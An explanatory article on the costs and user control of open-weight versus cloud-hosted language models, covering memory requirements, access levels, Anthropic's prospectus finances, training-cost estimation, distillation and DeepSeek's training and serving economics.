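# Open-weight and cloud-hosted language models: what they cost and what their users control

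## What open weights and hosted access are

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which fragment of text is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some makers restrict who can have them. Anthropic, for example, shares the weights of its Claude models only with its cloud partners and sells access over the internet, which makes Claude a closed model. Other makers, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, put the weights of many of their models online for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. A downloaded model can run on a laptop, on a company's servers, or in the data centre of a firm that charges other people to use it. How a user gets access to a model affects the price, the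 quality of the answers, and how much the user can learn about the model, change it and rely on it.

### Weights, tokens and training

A model's weights are the strengths of the connections in its neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, an algorithm runs through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Post-training then refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for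 good answers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour, and anyone who holds the weights can attempt it.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A cost figure that covers only the final training run, the computation that produces the released model, leaves out the many experiments developers run beforehand.

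Running a trained model to answer requests is called serving, or inference. The model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and hosts also measure and price use in tokens. At each step of the answer, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li's *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), the next word in a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates might be "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 or "hold" with 0.1. Software picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In ChatGPT, each round involves multiplying by a matrix of hundreds of billions of weights, according to the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer.

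### Where a prompt goes

When someone types a question into Gemini, Google's assistant, the text reaches the edge of Google's network, and routing systems send it to a machine in a data centre. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes that machine as a host computer, with ordinary processors and memory, connected to one or more trays of accelerators. Cisco (2026), which makes network equipment, lists the stops that a hosted prompt typically makes on the way, including a gateway that receives the request, a tokenizer that splits it into tokens and a scheduler that assigns the work to chips.

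The accelerators first process the whole prompt (prefill), then produce the answer one token at a time (decoding). They save intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid redoing the calculations for earlier tokens at every step. They also process several users' requests together in a batch, which keeps the expensive chips busy and lowers the cost of each answer.

Google keeps extra machines idle to handle surges and breakdowns. Elsworth and colleagues measured 0.24 watt-hours of energy for the median Gemini text prompt in May 2025, including these idle machines, the host computers and the cooling. A narrower method, which mostly counts the working accelerators, gives about 0.10 watt-hours. Evidently, a good part of what a host supplies is the equipment around the chips.

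Users see little of this. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for answers of the same quality from each, so customers need not know which one handled their request. More than one model may also handle a prompt. Gemini uses additional models for tasks such as classifying and routing prompts, and ChatGPT combines several models with content processing and web access. Developers building a hosted model into their own software usually go through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

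On a laptop, the whole path lies inside one machine. A widely used program for this is llama.cpp, which the programmer Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors. It loads the weights into memory and does the arithmetic for each token. Lee, Li and Widder (2026) explain in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* that the machine has to stream billions of weights from memory to the processor for every token, and that in many local uses this takes longer than the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory, therefore largely determines the speed of the answer. Whether the model runs at all depends first on how much memory the laptop has.

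### How much memory a model needs

The rule for the weights is simple:

bytes needed = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Qwen3.8-27B, for example, is an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026. The original version stores each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights take up 54 GB, more memory than most laptops have. At 8 bits per parameter they take up 27 GB, and at 4 bits, 13.5 GB.

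Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. This saves memory and speeds up local use because there are fewer bytes to move, but the weights become less precise and the answers sometimes get worse. The loss in quality has to be measured, and a model's published scores may not reflect it. FriendliAI, which distributes a quantized copy of Qwen3.8-27B, warns that the scores on Qwen's page come from the 16-bit original.

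Running the model also takes memory beyond the weights. ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B*, a page of hardware estimates, adds 2 GB of key-value cache for a text of about 8,000 tokens and 2.5 GB for the running software, for a total of about 17 GB for the 4-bit version. (ApX counts in binary gigabytes, in which 13.5 GB of weights becomes 12.57.) This total just fits on an Apple computer with 24 GB of memory, of which ApX treats 18 as usable. The cache estimate looks high, since according to Qwen's model card only 16 of the model's 64 layers have a cache that grows with every token.

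Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, which means that every token passes through all of its weights. Many larger models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the weights, called the active parameters. Li, He and colleagues (2026) write in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that the total parameter count measures what a machine must store, while the active count is a better guide to the computation per token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an older Qwen model, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, less than a tenth of the total. The machine must still store all of them, which takes 470 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 118 GB at 4 bits. Because the design greatly reduces computation but not storage, it suits a data centre better than a laptop.

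### From fully closed to fully open source

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access that makers can choose from when they release a model. The examples below are theirs except for OLMo, which the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open source network, lists as open source.

| Level of access | What users can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
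| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access to the model | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model through the maker's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also examine how the makers trained the model, within the licence's limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
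| Fully open | Use, change and share all of it without restriction | OLMo |

Most downloadable models are not open source, although people often use the term for every model in the last three rows. Open source software comes with its source code, the form in which a programmer would choose to change it. Weights are closer to a finished product. Someone who has them can run and adjust them, but cannot tell from them how to recreate the model.

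The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, has tried to define the equivalent for AI. Its *Open Source AI Definition* requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make those freedoms usable, developers must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They don't have to publish data they cannot share, as long as they describe it. In this respect the definition is less strict than the bottom row of the table.

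Meta's Llama models fail this test because their licence restricts use and because Meta supplies the code for running them but not the code for training them. A more permissive licence would not fix the second problem. Qwen3.8-27B is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, but its repository holds weights and configuration files, from which a user cannot learn what data the model was trained on.

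### Four ways to use a model

The seven levels matter less to a user than whether the weights are available and whose machine they run on. Together, these two factors give four access modes.

- Closed and hosted. The weights stay with the maker or its cloud partners. A company that wants Claude Opus or GPT-5.5 on its own hardware cannot have it, as *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) points out when choosing models for a comparison.
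- Open-weight on someone else's service. A host, meaning a company that runs a model for others, has downloaded the weights and sells access. It may or may not be the model's maker.
- Open-weight on servers the user controls, which is self-hosting. The user may own the servers or rent them.
- Open-weight on a personal device, such as a laptop or a phone.

The strongest models are usually closed. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's performance, at less than a year on prominent tests. In July, the best open-weight model on one broad index, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 51, compared with 56 for Claude Opus 4.8.

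A great deal of open-weight use happens in the cloud, which is easy to overlook because "open" suggests "local". Li and colleagues studied the market through AI Ping, a service that measures and routes requests to hosts, and found that 24 of the 29 companies on it offered at least one DeepSeek model. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted services, covers 19 offers of a single open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, including those from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

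*State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to more than 60 providers. In a later snapshot of OpenRouter traffic, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz attributed 69.1% of the tokens he could classify to open-weight models. None of that traffic ran on the developers' own laptops. OpenRouter's customers switch models easily and watch prices, so the open-weight share is probably higher there than elsewhere. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open source, estimates that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of revenue.

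A hosted copy can also differ from the model its maker published. Featherless AI hosts Qwen3.8-27B in 8-bit form and accepts about 32,000 tokens at a time, while the original can take 262,144 (*Qwen3.8-27B*, 2026). Qwen has announced its own hosted version, which accepts a million tokens.

### What a user can inspect, modify, rely on and be held to

Advocates of open weights tend to argue that they give users more control. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists cost, auditability, modifiability, privacy and ownership of decisions among the reasons for adoption. Four questions make the claim about control specific enough to check for both open weights and hosted access.

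The type of access affects how much the user can inspect, including which model is running, with which settings, and how it arrives at an answer. For example, someone with the weights can compute the full distribution of next-token probabilities directly. Where a closed API withholds it, Pesaranghader and Li write, the user has to estimate it by asking for many answers and counting how often each appears. A customer of an open-weight host is in between, and can study the public weights but can't directly inspect the copy that produced the answer.

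Any user can change the instructions in a prompt. Some makers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but customers can make only the kinds of change the maker supports, and the altered model stays with the maker. Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain or quantize them at will. They can also remove the model's safeguards against harmful requests, and Bengio and colleagues judge that open weights make this much easier to do and much harder to monitor.

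The host of a model repairs it and can correct a flaw for all users at once. The same control lets the host change the model without notice or withdraw it. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but its owner has to keep it running. That burden shows up in SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, which reports on a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers. More of them used open models than closed ones (79% against 71%), but only 51% of open-model users had them in production, compared with 63% of closed-model users. Developers complained far more about deployment, scaling and maintenance than about the models' performance.

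Users are bound by the terms they accept, including any bans on particular uses, and a host might have to hand over the records it keeps. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), a test of open-weight models on preparing data from long-running population studies, argues for running models on an institution's own hardware because no sensitive data leaves the building and no provider's data policy applies. It adds that there are no charges per query, though the institution pays for machines and electricity instead. Users who host a model themselves must still follow any conditions in its licence.

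## What a frontier company spends: Anthropic's accounts

Frontier companies, which develop models at or near the limit of what AI can do, seldom publish their costs. Anthropic had to when it decided to sell shares to the public. It submitted its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to US regulators on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. Readers can use the figures to work out what a leading closed model costs to develop and serve, and why a company with such costs would keep its weights private.

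### Revenue and compute

In the first six months of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Compute, the company's largest expense, here means the use of accelerators and the data centres around them.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
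|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 | −$0.6bn |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the compute figures for the second quarter, and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, gives those for the third. The first-quarter costs are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter costs. The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business. Compute made up more than half of that cost in the third quarter.

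Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $2.0 billion in non-cash charges from a donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts, and it made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. To get the lower price, a company has to predict its customers' demand years ahead, and it pays for unused chips if its prediction is too high.

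Much larger losses appeared in the headlines. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but Sacra attributes $94 billion of that to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, the notes do too, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid out no cash. Over the same nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

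Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Its compute that year cost $433 million, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note from the research organisation Epoch AI. That is more than ten dollars of compute for each dollar of revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, revenue was still less than 70 cents per dollar of compute. Investors funded the shortfall for years before revenue from customers began to cover it.

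### Research, serving and the 85% margin

Most of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went on research and development, which includes training, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Less than a third, or under $3 billion, is estimated to have gone on serving customers.

The headline of Palazzolo's article on the news site The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a more flattering number. A margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting costs, so it depends on which costs are subtracted. The 85% probably comes from subtracting only the cost of the compute that serves customers. If so, serving customers cost 15% of the first half's $16.3 billion in revenue, or about $2.4 billion. This is 27% of the compute bill, which fits Downing's "less than a third".

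A second margin subtracts all compute spending, including research. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a post on the investment blog AdValorem, gives a "compute gross margin" of 52% for the second quarter and 42% for the third, which matches the figures in the table. Sacra warns against reading the ratio of revenue to compute as an ordinary gross margin, because the compute figure includes spending beyond serving customers. After all operating costs, the third-quarter margin was minus 3%.

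If the reading of the 85% is right, then for every $100 customers paid in the first half, Anthropic spent about $15 on the compute that answered their requests, $40 on other compute, mostly for research and training, and $49 on staff, sales and everything else. That adds up to $104, so Anthropic would have made an operating loss even though it charged customers more than six times what it spent on the compute that answered their requests.

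### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026, because it mostly rents its chips and data centres. The rental contracts run for years, and published totals for them range from $269 billion to $895 billion, depending on what each total includes.

The highest figure, $895.4 billion, comes from the November amendment. According to Sacra, it covers all purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic had signed up to September 30 and afterward, including short-term deals and leases that had not yet begun. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. About half of the total falls due before 2031, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic may not end up paying the full amount, because AdValorem puts $213.8 billion under contracts that either allow termination or depend on conditions, such as the supplier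 obtaining financing.

The original prospectus left this total blank, so journalists reading it in October calculated their own. Tully counted seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases, worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that, which is the $441 billion in the article's headline. Downing's $800 billion covers contracts for TPUs and GPUs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure, presumably from a narrower selection of contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the lowest, at least $269 billion owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell Anthropic's models.

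Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return, and that many can leave at any time. At the end of September, they had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn, while $69.8 billion of its own commitments fell due over the following 12 months. The coming year looks manageable, because third-quarter revenue, repeated for four quarters, would come to $68 billion, and Anthropic had another $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. At the $70 to $78 a share proposed in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares Anthropic itself was selling would raise a further $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. The payments due in the 2030s, however, depend on customers who have not yet signed contracts.

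Anthropic does not buy most of this equipment, so others have to pay for it up front. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt raised to do this. Most of it, $34.5 billion, pays for Google's TPUs. Investors lend the money to a company created only for this deal, which buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

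Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the $24 billion of debt that Broadcom supports but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not, which gives an idea of how they see the risk. Part of the gap arises because holders of the unsupported debt are also repaid last, so Epoch AI treats the whole gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the firm that rents them on Anthropic's behalf defaults. Broadcom and Google take on these risks because they profit when more TPUs go into use.

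### Estimating the cost of a training run

Companies rarely say what it cost to train a particular model. Outsiders estimate it from the amount of arithmetic involved:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications in the training run. The peak rate is the number a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that rate that chips achieve in practice, since they spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Multiplying the peak rate by utilisation and by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, gives the useful work one chip does in an hour. Dividing the total arithmetic by this gives the number of chip-hours, which the last term converts to dollars.

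A hypothetical training run uses 5×10²⁶ FLOP on chips that have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run at 35% utilisation and cost $2 per chip-hour. Each chip does 1.26×10¹⁸ useful operations in an hour, so the run needs about 397 million chip-hours and costs about $794 million. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would take 165 days.

Outsiders usually have to guess two of the inputs to this calculation, utilisation and the price per chip-hour. For Chinese companies, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Within those ranges, the invented run could cost from about $600 million to $2.8 billion.

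Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, keeps the chips less busy than pre-training does because the model spends much of this stage writing text. At 5% utilisation, the same arithmetic costs seven times as much as at 35%. As developers do more of their training this way, outsiders can infer less about the bill from the FLOP count.

The example training run is larger than most of Anthropic's real ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites the company's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the example's prices and utilisation, a run of that size would cost less than $159 million. At 5% utilisation, it would cost up to $1.1 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in one quarter, so its final training runs probably account for a small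 part of that spending.

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), the standard history of training costs, Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training runs for the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's newer numbers cover companies' total compute spending. Josh You calculates that Anthropic's has grown fourfold a year since 2023, to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, and that OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. These totals also include experiments and serving, so their faster growth does not mean that the cost of a final run is now rising faster than Cottier and colleagues found.

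### How much of the research bill is the final run

Denain and Wu's study, which Epoch AI published in March 2026, gives the best available answer. It builds on an earlier Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. That estimate covered only one company in one year. Denain and Wu could check whether the pattern held elsewhere because two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute.

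| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% |

For MiniMax and Z.ai, the totals in the third column come from the companies' own documents, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs. They matched each period of spending with the models released in a period starting one quarter later, since a company pays for training before it releases the result. They took the FLOP for each model from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula above, using the specifications of Nvidia's H800 chip. Because the inputs were uncertain, they ran the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing a utilisation and a price at random from their assumed ranges and applying both to every model.

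Denain and Wu describe the error bars on all three shares as wide. They give an interval for only one share, MiniMax's without its Hailuo video models, which has a median of 12.2% and a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. MiniMax's higher share, which includes Hailuo, thus depends heavily on those models, and training just one of them, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The 12.2% is somewhat too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the research behind them in the total. The study puts utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, a difference large enough to matter for models that relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

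Z.ai's total mostly covers computing services from other companies and leaves out hardware that Z.ai owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The percentages also measure spending rather than arithmetic. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer useful operations than a dollar spent on final training. Final runs must therefore make up a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

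Despite these doubts, the main finding looks solid. To reach half of research compute, the final run would have to cost more than twice the central estimate at MiniMax and about four times the central estimate at Z.ai. The cost of the final run alone, such as the figure DeepSeek published for its V3 model, is therefore a poor measure of what it cost to develop the model.

### Cheaper routes for followers

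If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that learns this from someone else can save a great deal. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, a follower that knew exactly what to train would have needed about $500 million of compute instead of $5 billion. No real follower knows that much, but Denain and Wu list several ways of learning part of it. Ideas spread through papers and rumours. Competitors can study a model's behaviour to infer how its developers built it. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps, because a team can then concentrate on it.

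A more direct route is distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The follower sends many requests to a strong model, saves the answers and uses them as training examples. This requires only access to the strong model's service, not its weights. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, did.

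A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens. At that price, 13 million answers of 2,000 tokens each (an invented length) would cost $520,000, plus a charge for the prompts. That is less than half a percent of MiniMax's annual spending on research compute. The follower still has to pay for its own training and can learn only from what appears in the answers, but it gets worked examples from a model that cost billions to develop.

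Others can copy some of what is in a model even when its weights are closed, but the maker has a chance to notice. Anthropic could count MiniMax's exchanges because they passed through its own service, and a host can also block the accounts responsible. If the weights were public, a competitor could generate as many answers as it liked on its own machines, and could start from the model itself instead of imitating it.

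How much followers save is harder to establish. A company that skips the experiments should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, at 22.6%, but Z.ai does not. Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, a possible sign that it learned from Claude's output, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because GLM-5 could have picked up the habit from AI-written text on the web. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars. Z.ai may also have learned a lot from others and spent the savings on more experiments, in which case its share for final runs would not reveal the savings.

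### Why a fixed cost favours closed weights

The business case for keeping weights closed starts from the difference between two kinds of cost. Development is a fixed cost, which the company pays once, however many people use the model. Serving costs something for every token. The price has to cover both:

price per token = serving cost per token + development cost ÷ number of tokens sold

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and $3 per million tokens to serve, and its maker expects to sell 1,000 trillion tokens before a better model replaces it (these numbers are invented). Development comes to $5 per million tokens, so the maker must charge $8 to break even. If it publishes the weights, another host with the same serving costs can sell the same model for $4 at a profit, because that host didn't pay for development. The maker can then match the $4 price and recover only $1 billion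 of its $5 billion, or keep charging $8 and give customers little reason to buy from it.

Anthropic's accounts fit this description well. If serving takes about 15% of revenue, most of what customers pay goes towards costs that a rival host with a copy of the weights would not have. But Anthropic has little room to absorb lower prices. A 20% drop in prices, with no increase in use, would have cost it $3.3 billion in the first half of 2026, when it already had an operating loss of $0.7 billion.

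The argument assumes that other hosts can get enough chips to take over the customers, which is doubtful in 2026 for a very large model. Anthropic had to pay extra for short-term capacity, and a rival host starting from nothing would face the same market. While capacity is scarce, competition lowers prices more slowly than the example suggests, and the maker of a published model keeps some of its margin. The maker may also serve its model more efficiently than others can, at least at first.

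Closed weights also protect less than the example implies, because customers can switch to another model that is nearly as good. Hobart (2026) argues in *Understanding Anthropic* that businesses with high capital costs tend to support several large competitors, as cloud computing does, and expects the same of AI. Anthropic estimates that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Sacra says the company is under pressure from OpenAI's lower prices and from cheaper Chinese open-weight models that customers can adapt and run through other hosts. Because the capability lag is less than a year, a closed model has limited time to earn back what it cost.

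If the argument is right, companies that make their money elsewhere should be more willing to publish weights, because they don't depend on the margin per token. Several cases fit this prediction. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, published the weights of its Llama models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run models, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. Alibaba, which rents out cloud computing, has published weights for its Qwen models. Cheap and widely available models benefit companies that sell chips or computing.

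Google earns most of its money from advertising, rents out cloud computing and designs its own chips. It stands to profit from Anthropic's use of those chips, called TPUs, even though Claude competes with Gemini. With this other income, Google could afford to give Gemini away too, but it keeps Gemini closed, although it has published the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. Evidently, being able to afford to publish a model isn't reason enough to do it. An exclusive model can still draw people to Google's search engine, office software and cloud service, and publishing it would give competitors the same advantage.

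A company may also keep its weights closed because it worries that people will misuse downloaded models, whatever its finances. Once a newer version has taken over the sales, publishing the older model loses the company little revenue, and Elon Musk's company xAI has published older Grok models. Anthropic has not published older Claude models, and fixed costs alone do not explain why.

Developers that spend much less can publish weights without another business to support them. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with $5 billion for OpenAI, according to Denain and Wu. A company with so much less to recover can get by on a thinner margin or a smaller share of customers, and free weights can bring it attention that it would otherwise have to pay for. MiniMax also earned about a third of its 2025 revenue from its Hailuo video models.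 Moonshot fits this explanation less well, because it publishes the weights of Kimi K3, a far larger model that competes directly with closed models.

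## How DeepSeek trains and serves open-weight models cheaply

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, publishes the weights of its models and charges far less for hosted access than Anthropic charges for Claude Opus. It has also published what one training run and one day of serving cost, which most AI companies keep private. Some of its savings come from the design of its models, and anyone who downloads the weights gets those savings too. Others come from processing many requests together, which requires many chips and many users.

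### The $5.6 million training run

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made with slower connections for the Chinese market.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
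| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328m |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238m |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010m |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576m |

DeepSeek counted the chip-hours it used for training, but it assumed a figure for what the chips would cost to rent per hour. The whole run took just under two months on 2,048 chips.

The total covers only the final training run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, so any failed attempts before the final run are not counted. During the final run, DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of having a cluster for the rest of the year. Renting 2,048 chips for 12 months at $2 per chip per hour would cost $36 million. Post-training looks cheap at $10,000 partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning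 from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, whose training does not appear to be included.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up between 10% and 23% of research compute at three other developers. If the same was true of DeepSeek, a $5.6 million run would mean that its research compute cost $24 million to $56 million in total. This is a guess, because the estimates don't cover DeepSeek.

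The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, so the model cost more than that to develop. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic disciplines, compares the figure with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and calls V3 significantly more cost-efficient. That comparison is fair only if the GPT-4 estimates also cover only the final run. GPT-4 also came out 21 months earlier, when chips were slower and training methods less efficient. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) reproduces the verdict of an AI fact-checker that dismissed the $5.6 million as a "community-derived estimate", although it appears in DeepSeek's own report.

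The figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. Its dollar prediction is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper chips. V3 therefore fits the known relationship between a model's size and its training cost. It was cheap to train mainly because each token uses about an eighteenth of the weights.

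DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 16-bit ones. And it reduced the time chips spend waiting for data from one another. In a mixture of experts, the weights are divided into groups called experts. The experts used for a token may be on different machines, which then have to exchange data. DeepSeek arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating during nearly all of these exchanges.

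### How a server writes an answer

During prefill, the server already has all the tokens of the prompt, so a chip can load a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. This keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy.

Decoding uses the chip much less efficiently because each new token depends on the one before it. For each token, the chip has to read every active weight from memory again and does very little arithmetic with each one.

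The model also has to take the earlier text into account. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To write a new token, it uses the keys of all the earlier tokens to work out which of them matter, then combines their values accordingly. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. Each conversation needs its own cache, which grows with every token. In a standard design, the chip has to read the whole cache at every step.

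V3's design makes the cache much smaller. Each layer makes 128 of these comparisons in parallel. For each comparison, a standard design would store a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers, which comes to 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 instead stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, plus 64 numbers that carry the token's position. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, this comes to about 70 KB per token. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025) gives 516 KB per token for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which has fewer parameters than V3.

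A server can keep a cache after it finishes answering. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, such as a long set of instructions, the server loads the saved cache and skips that part of the prefill. Hosts call this a cache hit and charge less for those tokens.

### What a token costs to produce

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple model of decoding on one chip. At each step the chip reads the weights and does the arithmetic, and since it can do both at once, the slower of the two determines how long the step takes:

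step time = max(weight bytes ÷ memory bandwidth, 2 × parameters × batch ÷ FLOP/s)

cost per token = chip price per second × step time ÷ batch

Here "batch" is the number of requests processed together, each of which gets one new token per step. The 2 is there because each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token.

A 27-billion-parameter dense model at 8 bits, such as Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 GB of weights. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second, such as Nvidia's H100, reads them in 8.06 milliseconds. It has to read them for every token, so a single user gets 124 tokens per second. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost $4.48. The arithmetic for each token takes about 0.03 milliseconds at the H100's peak of roughly 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

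If 64 people use the model at once, the chip still reads the weights only once per step. The arithmetic still takes less time than reading the weights, so the step takes just as long but produces 64 tokens, and the cost falls to $0.07 per million tokens.

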